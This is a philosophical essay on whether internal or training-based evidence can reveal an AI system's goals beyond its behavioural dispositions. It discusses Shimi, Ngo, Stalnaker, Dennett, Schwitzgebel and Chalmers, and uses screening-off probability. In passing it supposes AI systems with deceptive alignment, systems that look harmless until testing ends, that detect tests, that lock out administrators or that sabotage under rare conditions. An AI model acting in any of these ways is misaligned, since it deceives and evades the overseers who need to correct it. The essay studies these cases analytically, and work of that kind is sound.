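# Can an AI system's goals be evidenced by anything other than its dispositions to behave?

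## The question and the argument behind it

An AI system's goal is what it aims at, such as winning a game of Go, finishing a user's errand, or something its developers never intended. Researchers can look for evidence of a system's goals by watching what it does. They can also examine the computation inside it or study how its developers trained it, but it is much less clear what these methods add. If having a goal is just tending to act in certain ways, examining the computation seems to be an indirect way of finding out how the system will act. If a goal is something else, such as a structure that produces the actions, examining the computation might reveal facts about the system's goals that no amount of behaviour could.

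### Networks, training and dispositions

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. The input, such as a piece of text, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, sums them, applies a simple rule and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations, and the last layer's results are the output. The activations change with each input, while the weights stay the same. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the output is a set of probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. A separate program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

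Engineers can print out every weight of a neural network and still have little idea what it will do. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives this as the reason researchers train probes, which are small classifiers meant to detect some feature from a network's activations.

Training sets the weights, starting from random values. For a language model, the training program compares the network's prediction with the word that actually came next in some text, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers usually add further rounds that train the model on example answers or use a reward function to score its outputs. Nobody writes a goal into the weights by hand. Many different sets of weights would do equally well on the training data but give different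 outputs on other inputs. Which set training produces depends partly on its inductive biases, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

Suppose someone suspects that a language model on a company's server has the goal of locking out human administrators, an example from Rajcic and Søgaard. Behavioural evidence would be the commands the model issues. Internal evidence would come from its weights and activations. Researchers might train a probe on systems that clearly pursue such a goal and hope that the probe also works on this one. Training-based evidence would come from the data, rewards and procedure that produced the model, which might show whether any stage of training rewarded it for keeping people out.

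The argument about what such evidence shows depends on the idea of a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. The usual example is fragility. A glass is fragile because it would shatter if someone struck it, even if nobody ever does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing about an object's actual behaviour seems necessary for it to have its dispositions. Philosophers have often applied the idea to minds. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), compares a fragile thing, which would break if struck, to an irascible man, who would become angry if provoked, although he rejects this simple "would if" formula as a definition. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, gives the example of belief, which he describes as a disposition to behave appropriately in certain circumstances.

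An AI system also has tendencies to act in situations it has never met. Its counterfactual behaviour is what it would do in those situations, and its dispositional profile is everything it would do in every possible circumstance, tested or not. The profile is vastly larger than any record of tests. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether their mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, still go if it could only eat the cheese later, or go for cheese in a different grid. An observer can't answer any of these questions by watching one run through one grid, and each answer would change what goal the observer should attribute to the mouse.

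This gap between the test record and the profile is a practical worry because a system could behave well in every test and badly later, even without any intent to deceive. If programs are trained to find cheese that is always in the same corner, one that heads for the corner earns the same rewards as one that heads for cheese, and the two behave differently only when somebody moves the cheese. AI safety researchers also discuss deceptive alignment, in which a system has a goal its developers did not intend and behaves as they wish during training because doing so serves that goal later. A commenter on *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, a 2021 survey by the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi and colleagues, said this possibility makes observed behaviour an insufficient basis for judging a system's goals. The commenter also wanted a way to predict the behaviour of future systems from how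 developers would train them, which no record of past behaviour can supply.

### Shimi and Ngo on anger

In a short 2020 essay, Shimi had already defended an unusually explicit version of the view that internal structure is only a means of predicting behaviour. The discussion beneath the essay, mostly with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, contains most of the important arguments.

The essay was about goal-directedness, the property of pursuing goals at all. People in AI safety want to know whether goal-directed systems are dangerous, and whether systems without goals could compete with them. Shimi argued that danger and competitiveness depend only on what a system does, so a property that predicts them should also depend only on what the system does. Otherwise two systems could be equally safe and competitive but differ in goal-directedness, and goal-directedness would not reliably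 predict either. On this view, if a machine with a giant lookup table inside and a machine with a little person inside would always act alike, they are equally goal-directed. Researchers may have to examine a system's source code to find out how goal-directed it is, but Shimi thought the definition should not depend on the code.

Ngo thought this was a bad argument, because goal-directedness isn't necessarily the only thing that determines how safe a system is. Two people can be equally angry but not equally dangerous, for example if one of them is tired and goes to bed. He added that defining anger by behaviour would miss much of what anger is, since angry people fantasise about punching someone, and people who are not angry can pretend to be.

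Shimi narrowed the example by supposing that he only wants to know whether Ngo will punch him. Anger makes a punch more likely, but most angry people hit nobody, and people in a boxing gym hit each other without anger. If Ngo would act in exactly the same way whether he was really angry or pretending, the difference would have no bearing on the punch, and Shimi would ignore it for this purpose. He specified that he meant Ngo's behaviour in all situations at all times, which nobody could ever know. In Shimi's view, anyone who knows less than that has to look inside Ngo, and doing so is a more efficient way to extrapolate Ngo's behaviour.

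Ngo doubted that people could learn anything about real systems from the imagined pair. He could not see how anyone would build two generally intelligent systems that behave identically in every situation unless their cognition was basically the same. An infinite lookup table would be an exception in theory, but he compared reasoning from that case to demanding that a rocket engineer's concept of length still work for parts travelling at the speed of light. He also held that knowing how a program such as AlphaGo chooses its moves helps people predict its moves in positions nobody has seen it play.

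Another commenter found a gap in the inference itself. A property can predict behaviour without being a property of behaviour, because it may be the cause. A virus predicts a fever, and the doctor may care only about the fever, but the virus is not a pattern of temperatures. If goals stand to actions as the virus stands to the fever, two systems could act alike and differ in their goals, and the goals would still be useful for prediction. This seems to me​an

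 that Shimi's premises could all be true and his conclusion still not follow.

Shimi conceded most of this, telling Ngo that the argument from prediction probably failed and accepting the causal criticism too. He still maintained that two systems with the same complete behaviour should count as equally goal-directed, but admitted that he had no conclusive argument for it. About a year later, in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he called his earlier ideas confused. He wrote that he did not mean that people should avoid ascribing beliefs and desires to systems, or that only behaviour is useful for checking whether a system has goals. He thought that checking this probably requires structural knowledge, because such knowledge is probably the only tractable way to find out what a system will do. He had also come to see value in reasoning from a system's training data, learning algorithm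 and inductive biases to the beliefs it might have.

Shimi kept the claim that people who worry about goal-directed AI really care about a range of possible behaviours, and that they need to understand that range better. This is easier to defend than his original thesis, but it is a different thesis, because someone can care only about what a system will do and still think that its goals are inner causes of what it does. In the comments, a reader raised the problem of a system that temporarily adopts whatever behaviour suits it. Shimi's first reaction was that such a system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it. That may be right about the system's full behavioural profile, but it is little help to a tester whose tests end before that point.

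### The argument step by step

Shimi wrote about goal-directedness in general. The same reasoning applies to particular goals, and in that form it is short:

1. To have a goal is to have certain behavioural dispositions.
2. Whatever is evidence for a goal is therefore evidence for those dispositions.
3. So internal and training-based evidence only predicts unobserved behaviour.

Premise 1 is dispositionalism about goals, and whether step 2 holds depends on how strictly one takes it. If the goal and the dispositions are identical, step 2 holds, because anything that raises the probability of the goal raises the probability of the dispositions by the same amount. But someone might hold that a goal consists of the dispositions plus something more, such as an inner representation of the outcome. Having the goal would then entail having the dispositions without being the same as having them, and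 step 2 would fail.

Evidence for a claim need not be evidence for what the claim entails. For example, if someone draws a card face down from a pack and a truthful friend reports that it is a king, the probability that it is the king of hearts rises from 1/52 to 1/4. The probability that it is red stays at 1/2, even though the king of hearts is a red card. Internal evidence could similarly bear on the "something more" without changing any forecast of behaviour.

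The reverse inference is no safer. If the friend reports a diamond, the card is certainly red and certainly not the king of hearts. Roche and Sober (2019), in *Inference to the Best Explanation and the Screening-Off Challenge*, note that there are well-known counterexamples to the principle that evidence for a consequence is evidence for whatever entails it. For AI, this means that a finding that makes good test behaviour more probable does not necessarily support the hypothesis that the system has the goal its developers intended, and might instead support the hypothesis that it aims to look harmless until the tests are over.

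Premise 1 also leaves open which dispositions go with which goal. Rajcic and Søgaard are pessimistic about this because they think behavioural and internal approaches both assume that researchers can list the possible goals and specify them precisely enough to look for them. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness only indicates how well some formal model fits the system. If they are right, the problem affects all evidence about goals, internal as well as behavioural.

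The "only" in step 3 makes internal evidence sound second-rate, which the premises don't support. If a goal is a set of dispositions that extends to untested circumstances, then test results are also evidence for it only insofar as they support a forecast about those circumstances. A tester who has read ten thousand good answers still has to infer the disposition from them. The forecast may also be about something that never happens. A model might be disposed to sabotage its work under a condition that never arises, just as a glass is still fragile if a museum keeps it safe forever.

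### What "distinct evidence" can mean

People may disagree about whether anything other than behavioural dispositions can be evidence of an AI system's goals because they have different senses of "distinct" evidence in mind. For example, a manufacturer who wants to know whether a glass is fragile can strike others from the same batch, examine this one's structure under a microscope, or read the log of the furnace that made it. These sources of evidence are distinct, but they all bear on the same fact, the fragility of the glass.

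These methods also go wrong in different ways. The striking test misleads if the broken glasses were not typical of the batch, the microscope if the theory connecting structure with breaking is mistaken, and the log if the furnace thermometer was faulty. Much the same is true of methods for studying an AI system. Behavioural tests can miss the circumstance that matters, or the system may detect that it is being tested. A probe can pick up a feature that merely accompanied the goal in the probe's training examples. Training records can mislead because several goals would have earned the same rewards. Because these errors have different causes, agreement between the methods is stronger evidence than another round of one of them, and a dispositionalist can accept this without giving up any part of their position.

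Evidence might instead be distinct because it bears on a different fact. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021) gives an example from computer science. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that moves between states as it reads symbols. In a deterministic automaton, each symbol leads to exactly one next state, while in a non-deterministic one it may lead to several. A deterministic automaton can emulate a non-deterministic one, and its behaviour is then non-deterministic although its mechanism is deterministic. Someone who inspects the mechanism can learn that it is deterministic, which the emulated behaviour does not reveal.

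Under Premise 1, goals are not like that. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) starts from the opposite view and proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one. The distinction makes sense only if there is a further fact about the mechanism for the tests to find, though a dispositionalist would dispute whether that fact deserves the name "goal". The numbered argument is therefore an argument against goals being a separate fact from behavioural dispositions. It gives no reason to deny that internal evidence comes from a different source than behavioural evidence or is open to different errors.

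### The screening-off test

Probability theory can make the dispute about a different fact more exact, using what Hans Reichenbach called "screening off." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* defines the term this way: C screens A off from B when A and B are independent conditional on C. Once someone knows C, learning A no longer changes the probability of B.

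Let G be the hypothesis that a system has a certain goal, F its full dispositional profile, and I the facts about its internals. The test is whether

P(G | F, I) = P(G | F).

The right-hand side is the probability of the goal for someone who knows everything the system would ever do, and the left-hand side is the probability for someone who also knows its internals. If the two are equal, the profile screens off the internals from the goal.

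A strict dispositionalist has to say that the two probabilities are equal. If the goal just is part of the profile, then knowing the profile settles whether the system has the goal, so P(G | F) is already 0 or 1 and no further fact can change it. Roche and Sober observe that equalities of this kind hold trivially when the probability is already 1. A "yes" reached this way therefore only restates premise 1. Someone could also say "yes" and reject premise 1. If Ngo is right that identical behaviour in every situation would take basically the same cognition, then someone who knew the profile could work out the relevant internals from it, and being told them would add nothing, even if the goal were an inner state. A "no" does count against strict dispositionalism, but only people who already think that a goal can vary while the profile stays fixed will give that answer.

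Counting cases will not resolve the matter either, because nobody can count how many systems with a given profile have a given goal without first deciding what a goal is. Counting does work in the medical example to which Roche and Sober applied the test in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant* (2013). They asked how probable it is that a person who got lung cancer after the age of 50 had smoked heavily before that. Population figures, which come from counting smokers, give a probability, and learning that the smoking would explain the cancer does not change it.

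All this concerns the full profile, which nobody has. A tester has only a finite sample of it, and a "yes" to the question about the profile does not carry over to the sample. Roche and Sober describe a parallel case in biology. Suppose that, in a species with one parent per offspring, an offspring's having some trait screens off the parent's having it from the grandoffspring's having it. Someone who knows that the offspring has the trait then learns nothing more about the grandoffspring by hearing about the parent. But for someone who has not seen the offspring, the parent's trait may be very good evidence about the grandoffspring.

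The same point holds for goals. Write b for the behaviour that testers have actually observed. If the full profile does screen off the internals, the probability of the goal given the tests and the internals is

P(G | b, I) = Σ P(G | F) × P(F | b, I),

where the sum runs over all the profiles F that are compatible with b. The internals are missing from the first factor, which is what screening off amounts to. They remain in the second. Learning about them changes the probability of the goal whenever it shifts weight from profiles that include the goal to profiles that do not, or the other way round. A system that would behave well everywhere and a system that would behave well only under test can share the same b, and an internal finding that favours one over the other is evidence about the goal on the dispositionalist's own terms. The formula is in effect step 3 in symbols. Internal evidence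 works by way of predictions about the rest of the profile, and for anyone with a finite number of tests those predictions can matter a great deal.

Facts that are irrelevant to one question may still be needed to answer another. Roche and Sober recall the statistician R. A. Fisher's suggestion that smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that a single gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke. The probability that a given patient smoked could be the same whether smoking or the gene causes the cancer, but what would happen if people stopped smoking would differ greatly. The commenter on *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* similarly argued that developers who find they have built an AI system with a dangerous goal need to know why the goal emerged and how to change the training so that it does not happen again. Someone who knew the system's full profile of dispositions would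 still need that information.

Applying the test to computer programs raises a further difficulty. A network's weights and the program that runs it fix its output probabilities for every input, so what it would do on a given input follows mathematically from facts its developers already have. Standard Bayesian theory assumes a reasoner who knows all such consequences, and for this reason Roche and Sober accept that screening off is a poor test of the relevance of purely logical facts. Such a reasoner could compute every response from the weights and would learn nothing about those responses from testing or probing the network. Real developers can compute the response to one input at a time and cannot survey the rest. For the test to apply to them, I has to stand for a particular finding, such as a probe reading, and the probabilities have to be those of someone with limited computing power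 who has the weights but does not know most of what follows from them.

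## Goals defined by dispositions and patterns of behaviour

Premise 1, that to have a goal is to have certain behavioural dispositions, has a long history in the philosophy of mind. Gilbert Ryle defended a general version of it in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued that people who call a man vain are describing how he tends to act, and would act, in a wide range of situations, rather than reporting hidden inner events that cause his actions. Ryle added that such a tendency can show itself in many kinds of act. A brittle object breaks, but a vain man may talk about himself at dinner, seek out famous people and ignore criticism. A dispositional account of goals therefore does not require each goal to go with a single kind of action.

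Few philosophers now think that the mind consists only of behavioural dispositions. But a view of desire close to Ryle's is still so common that Timothy Schroeder, who rejects it, called it the standard theory (cited in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, *AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

### Stalnaker's definition applied to a chess program

In an influential 1984 account, Robert Stalnaker defined desiring that P as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to make P true if one's beliefs were true.

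For a chess program, P could be that it checkmates its opponent. The program's stored rules and its record of where the pieces stand can serve as its beliefs. We can test whether it has the goal by checking whether the move it would choose in a given position would tend to lead to checkmate if the record were correct. The test has to cover many positions, including ones that no game will ever reach. On this theory, if the moves generally pass, the program wants to checkmate its opponent, and nothing else has to be true of it.

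The clause about beliefs accounts for mistakes. Suppose a fault deletes an enemy bishop from the program's record of the board. The program moves its queen next to the enemy king, which would be checkmate if the bishop were gone, and the bishop takes the queen. The move loses the game, but it still counts as evidence that the program was trying to win. The word "tend" allows for weak players, since a program that often overlooks a checkmate can still be aiming for one.

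Checkmating the opponent also ends the game, so a few victories fit the goal of finishing games as well as they fit the goal of winning them. If the program could end a game sooner by letting itself be checkmated, it would do so if its goal were to finish games, but not if its goal were to win them.

Chalmers (2025) gives a similar principle linking belief, desire and action in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, and also uses a chess example. He imagines a "thought log" that would list a system's attitudes as they occur. In his sample log, the system has the goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, acquires the goal of making that move, and makes it. A dispositionalist can accept every line of such a log as true, but would deny that each line has to match a separate item inside the machine.

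### The circularity objection

Stalnaker's definition of desire mentions beliefs, and his definition of belief mentions desires. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had objected to behaviourism in the 1950s on the grounds that no behaviour follows from a desire alone. A woman who wants to stay dry will take an umbrella if she thinks it is raining, but not if she thinks it is sunny or that the umbrella has a hole in it. Defining her desire by what she would do requires mentioning her beliefs, and defining those beliefs the same way requires mentioning her desires, so the definitions seem circular.

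The usual reply is that an observer assigns beliefs and desires together, like solving a pair of equations with two unknowns. Neither x + y = 10 nor x − y = 4 is enough to fix x by itself, but together they give x = 7 and y = 3. Similarly, the observer looks for a set of beliefs and desires that together would make sense of everything the system is disposed to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the dispositionalist's test as whether the system's dispositions, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

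A small example shows how further choices can separate a belief from a desire. Suppose an AI system can delete an old file. Let p be the probability it gives to somebody still needing the file, L the loss it attaches to deleting a file that somebody needs, and g the gain it attaches to freeing the space. If it maximises expected value, it deletes the file only when

g > pL.

A system with p = 0.5 and L = 10 will make the same decision about the file as one with p = 0.05 and L = 100, however much space is at stake, because pL = 5 for both. The first thinks the file may well matter, while the second thinks it almost certainly doesn't but cares much more about being wrong. If each is offered a small reward for guessing correctly whether anybody needs the file, the first has no preference between the two guesses, while the second guesses that nobody does.

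I think this reply answers the charge of circularity, but two packages might still fit every possible choice equally well. Even the example works only if the system values the reward equally whether or not somebody needs the file. Formal proofs show that behaviour can fail to determine a system's goals in this way.

Because beliefs and goals are assigned jointly, evidence about what a system takes to be true can change which goals fit its actions. If a probe showed that the chess program had an accurate picture of the board when it gave away its queen, the move would be harder to reconcile with the goal of winning than if the bishop had been missing from that picture. A dispositionalist can accept this evidence, since on their view the probe provides information about how the program would play from there.

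### Dispositions to act, think and feel

Dispositional theories differ over which dispositions they include. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a theory narrow if it leaves out dispositions to have conscious experiences and wide if it includes them. On a wide theory, a woman who wants a promotion is disposed to work for it and also to feel pleased when she hears she got it. The hedonic theory of desire goes furthest in this direction, because it identifies desiring P with being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that P.

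The argument against internal evidence depends on a theory that defines goals only in terms of behaviour. If a goal consists partly in a disposition to feel something, a finding about the system's internals could be evidence about those feelings without changing any prediction of its behaviour, and step 3 would be false.

Dispositions to think pose a less obvious problem. The narrow theories that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe can include them, for example a disposition to draw a conclusion or to notice whatever bears on a goal. Thomas Scanlon and Neil Sinhababu have suggested that part of a desire's role is to direct attention. If a system could be disposed to attend to ways of escaping supervision without this ever affecting its behaviour, looking inside the system could reveal part of its goal that the full behavioural profile left out. Stalnaker's version avoids this problem because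 he identifies mental states by their role in explaining behaviour. The argument therefore works only if experience is irrelevant and every disposition to think ultimately reduces to dispositions to act.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give two reasons to leave experience out of the definition. Someone might do her duty because she wants to do what is right, yet take no pleasure in it. And if aliens visited Earth, people could plausibly learn what the aliens wanted while still being unsure whether they were conscious. Galen Strawson's imaginary "weather watchers" are a case against leaving experience out. They have experiences and seem to have beliefs and hopes about the weather, but they cannot act, so it is hard to see what their hopes could consist in on a purely behavioural theory.

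A wide theory of desire, such as the hedonic theory, could make the question disappear for AI. If AI systems have no experiences, then on the hedonic theory they have no desires to find evidence of. But a model disposed to lock out a company's administrators would cause the same trouble whether or not it felt anything, and the company would still need a word for that disposition.

### Schwitzgebel's superficialism

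The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a dispositional theory of belief in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. Superficialism about a property is the view that readily observed facts about a thing entirely determine whether it has the property. He uses "determine" to mean that these facts constitute the property, which is a stronger claim than that the two always occur together. Premise 1 is likewise a claim about what a goal consists in, so it would not follow from Richard Ngo's claim that identical behaviour in every situation takes basically the same cognition, even if that claim is true.

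On Schwitzgebel's account, someone believes that plaid dungarees are hideous if they are disposed to say so when asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, think less of a friend's taste for buying them, and so on. These dispositions hold only when other things are equal. A believer might keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings, or put on a pair to repel an unwanted suitor, and would be acting on the belief in both cases. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but her extraversion consists in the outgoing pattern, so a creature with a completely different brain and the same pattern would be just as extraverted.

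Schwitzgebel supports this with pairs of imaginary cases. In one pair, an alien whose internal architecture is as unlike a human's as possible recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, would never buy a pair except as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who does, while a being with human architecture has none of these dispositions. He expects most people to say that the alien has the belief and the human-like being does not. I find this persuasive, but the alien also has the matching feelings and thoughts, so the case supports a wide theory at least as well as a narrow one. A purely behavioural theory is less intuitive when applied to Ned Block's imagined machine, which looks up all its replies in an enormous table.

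Schwitzgebel's other main argument is that a dispositional concept of belief is more useful. If two friends had the same dispositions but different deep architectures, and the word "belief" applied to only one of them, people would soon want another word for what the friends had in common. They would use that word far more often, especially about new acquaintances whose architecture they had not examined, because they care about how others would act, feel and reason. This is a better argument than Adam Shimi's early one from prediction, because it is about which concept people have most use for. However, the most useful concept could vary with the job. An engineer who wants to remove a goal from a network may have more use for a word that picks out whatever produces the behaviour.

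His own theory of belief includes more than behavioural dispositions, so he thinks that a robot without consciousness could be at best a borderline believer. For practical use he introduces "belief*", which requires only the behavioural dispositions and any dispositions to think that can be explained in terms of them. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it would consistently say so when asked, usually rely on it when it is relevant to another answer, rarely deny it or claim not to know, draw the obvious conclusions from it, and continue to do all this unless it met new evidence. For a robot, he suggests a version of a test that psychologists give to children. Someone moves a patient's pills while a nursing robot is out of the room. If the robot goes to the drawer where they were kept, says that they should be there and starts searching, people will naturally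 explain its behaviour by what it believed.

The same approach gives a workable account of goals. A model might count as having the goal* of keeping a server running if it would generally choose actions that kept the server up, even when its main task was something else, would give up other things to keep the server up, and would rarely work against keeping it up without a reason. Premise 1 is true of goals* by definition.

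### The intentional stance and quasi-desires

Daniel Dennett's version of interpretationism starts from a method of prediction he called the intentional stance. The observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. In Dennett's view, a system whose behaviour this method predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. To keep thermometers from qualifying too easily, he required the method to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

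In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett recalled hearing the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was true and useful to anyone playing against the rival program, but its code contained no instruction to that effect. The tendency came from many parts of the program working together. If this is typical, a search for the component that holds a system's goal could fail even when the system has that goal.

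Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply both dispositionalism and interpretationism to a 2023 experiment in which language models controlled the characters of a simulated town called Smallville. Each character had a memory file written in English, which the surrounding program used to prompt the model for plans. One character's file gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited every resident, asked them what they would like to do, and used their suggestions. An observer who had never read the file would find these conversations hard to explain without supposing that the character wanted a party. The file stated what the character was supposed to want, but on either theory the character would not have wanted a party if the program had never used that line in making plans.

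Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in trusting ordinary interpretation, as Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. People reliably recognise when someone has answered a question, and they routinely say that language models answer questions. Cappelen and Dever argue that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so whatever justifies people in saying that a model answered also justifies them in ascribing beliefs and intentions to it, without examining the network first. At most, this argument shows that such ascriptions are reasonable by default, and people can lose that default justification when they learn more. The argument also does not establish what a goal is.

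In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers proposes a way of talking about such systems that avoids the dispute. He says that a system has a quasi-desire when its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as showing that desire. Interpretationists think that this is what a desire is, but Chalmers is only defining a new term and takes no position on whether quasi-desires are desires. He admits that quasi-desires are easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, quasi-desires to cover the whole flat. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Congdon objects that they are too easy to have, since even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He thinks that people will eventually have to decide whether a language model has real beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

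The new vocabulary works well for predicting what a model will do, but it can't settle whether premise 1 is true of goals. The premise is true of quasi-goals by definition, so the conclusion that internal evidence about quasi-goals is only a forecast of behaviour reflects how the word is defined.

### How much an interpreter may know

Interpretationists disagree about what evidence the interpreter can use. Donald Davidson imagined someone trying to understand a stranger's language and mind with no prior knowledge of either, by observing only how the stranger behaves in their surroundings. He held that there is nothing to learn about a speaker's beliefs beyond what a fully informed interpreter could learn.

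Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, gave his interpreter far more information. The interpreter has to work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl from all the facts about Karl as a physical system. According to Lewis, these include the masses and charges of the particles in Karl's body, his physical history, and how some of these facts depend causally on others. The interpreter could therefore look at neurons as well as gestures. Chalmers describes a counterpart for AI, in which the interpreter starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Lewis did not think of his problem as a real-life task, because nobody knows that much about a human being. Developers do have nearly all the corresponding facts about their own models, but they can't yet work out the models' goals from them.

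Lewis lets the interpreter see every physical fact about Karl, including facts about his neurons, but his principles of interpretation draw mainly on what Karl did and what happened to him, which someone could have observed from outside. One principle is that the interpretation should make Karl's behaviour rational. If Karl's arm goes up, he should turn out to have beliefs and desires that gave him a reason to raise it. Another is that Karl should believe and want roughly what the interpreter would have believed and wanted in his place, given the evidence he has met in his life. This second principle makes Karl's past relevant in its own right, which raises the question of whether a model's training could matter to its goals apart from what it predicts about the model's behaviour.

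Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, later called his statement of the problem "unduly individualistic", since Karl is not a unique being. If the interpreter considers Karl's whole kind, internal states matter more. A brain state that makes most people seek company could count as a desire for company in Karl too, even if some abnormality gives it unusual effects in him. To apply this to neural networks, we would first have to decide what a network's kind is. Copies of one model share all their weights, so they can't differ as Karl differs from his neighbours, and two separately trained models may share no recognisable internal states.

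If two interpretations of a system predict different moves in some untested position, an interpretationist can legitimately examine the system's internals to find out which move it would make. Even Davidson could allow this as a shortcut. It is harder to say whether an interpretationist may use internals to choose between two interpretations that both fit everything the system would ever do.

A strong chess program whose only outputs are moves could be interpreted as wanting to win and knowing that checkmating the opponent wins, or as wanting to lose and mistakenly believing that checkmating the opponent loses. Both interpretations predict the same move in every position. Davidson would reject the second under his principle of charity, because it attributes a gross error to the program without improving the predictions. Applying this principle requires no internal evidence. But suppose researchers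 found a component in the network that recorded the loser of each finished game as the winner. Anyone who counted this as evidence for the second interpretation would be saying that another program, with the same complete behaviour and a correct record, had a different goal, and would therefore be rejecting premise 1.

William Child distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable in the right way is enough, from a supplemented kind that adds background conditions. If one of those conditions concerns internal structure, internal evidence can bear on whether a system has a goal in a way that no forecast of behaviour could. The pure interpretationist can instead accept that there is no fact about which interpretation is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces this idea to W. V. Quine, who argued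 that there is never a single correct way of determining what someone means and believes. Chalmers observes that theories based on how a state is used often leave many such questions open, and that philosophers increasingly supplement them with facts about what information a state carries.

Child also distinguishes the claim that having a belief consists in being interpretable as having it from the weaker claim that the two always go together. Someone who denies that internal evidence can bear on goals separately from dispositions needs only the weaker claim, because two hypotheses that are certain to be true or false together have the same probability whatever the evidence.

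### Models that change with the prompt

All of these theories depend on a pattern of behaviour, but language models can behave so differently from one prompt to the next that some people doubt they have one. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles were better than eggs. It sometimes preferred waffles, sometimes preferred eggs and sometimes declined to choose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, contradicted itself within a single answer, naming iron first and then cobalt. He concluded that these models probably had no belief* about either matter, though they were very stable on widely known facts such as the capital of France. Both models are now old, and the periodic table mistake is poor evidence about current systems, but the philosophical point applies to any system whose answers vary like this. Millière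 and Buckner report the same concern in connection with *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, in which Goldstein and Levinstein find strong reasons to think that language models have internal representations but treat it as debatable whether these amount to stable beliefs.

Congdon thinks the problem is more serious than occasional inconsistency, because a model's quasi-beliefs reverse as soon as a user tells it to play a villain. He concludes that the model is predicting what a certain character would say in a certain context, and that a state a single prompt can reverse hardly deserves a psychological name. He accepts that some preferences persist across contexts, such as Anthropic's Claude models' support for animal welfare, but thinks there are few of them.

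Chalmers replies that interpretation requires only a core of consistency. A model may be too erratic on some subjects to have any quasi-beliefs or quasi-desires, and the interpreter should assign none there. He thinks experience with current models suggests a fairly extensive core elsewhere. In the abstract of a talk with the same title as his paper, published by the Simons Foundation, he also argues that the quasi-agents people talk to are not the underlying models but belong to particular conversations, each with its own memory. On that view, the villain and the helpful assistant may be two quasi-agents running on the same weights, rather than one agent that has changed its mind.

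Assigning goals to individual conversations is a good reply to the claim that no goal can be assigned at all, but it makes testing harder. A thousand well-behaved conversations are then evidence about a thousand quasi-agents, and testers need a separate argument that the next one will resemble them. Developers usually want to know what a set of weights would do under any prompt, including one written by a criminal. For that purpose, "would act as a villain if asked" is one of the model's dispositions, and it may be a stable one.

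Variation between contexts can also be informative. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, distinguish believing something from merely accepting it, which means treating it as a good enough basis for action. A barrister, for example, may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent. What she accepts changes with the stakes, while what she believes changes with the evidence, so an observer has to vary both the stakes and the evidence to tell acceptance from belief. Friedman and Duede argue that a probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones is too crude to do this, and that even perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for identifying its goals. Their example is a serious problem for anyone who takes one probe reading in one context as proof of an attitude, but less of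 a problem for a researcher who varies the stakes and the evidence and takes internal readings each time.

Even if the models' choices showed no pattern under any way of grouping the circumstances, a dispositionalist could also keep the theory and conclude that the models have no goals. Someone who thinks goals are internal states could disagree, because a network might consistently represent the same outcome while something else scrambled that representation's effects on the output.

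## What counts as behaviour, and how a disposition differs from its tests

A representation that never affects a network's output is a problem for dispositionalism only if behaviour includes only output. Kasirzadeh and McGeer point out in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems* that Ryle used the word more broadly, counting silent mental activity such as doing sums in one's head. If we apply his usage to neural networks, much of their internal computation could count as behaviour, and this would considerably change the meaning of the claim that internal evidence only predicts behaviour.

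### Where a model's behaviour ends

A model's final answers are behaviour on anyone's account. So are its tool calls, which are text commands in a fixed format that a surrounding program carries out, for example by deleting a file. If the program blocks the deletion, the command is still part of the model's dispositional profile.

A language model's output is a set of probabilities, so a model that would issue a destructive command once in ten thousand runs has a weak disposition to do so, even if no tester ever sees it happen. Kasirzadeh and McGeer note that people may reasonably call a dog aggressive even when an attack is unlikely, because a small chance is enough for some purposes.

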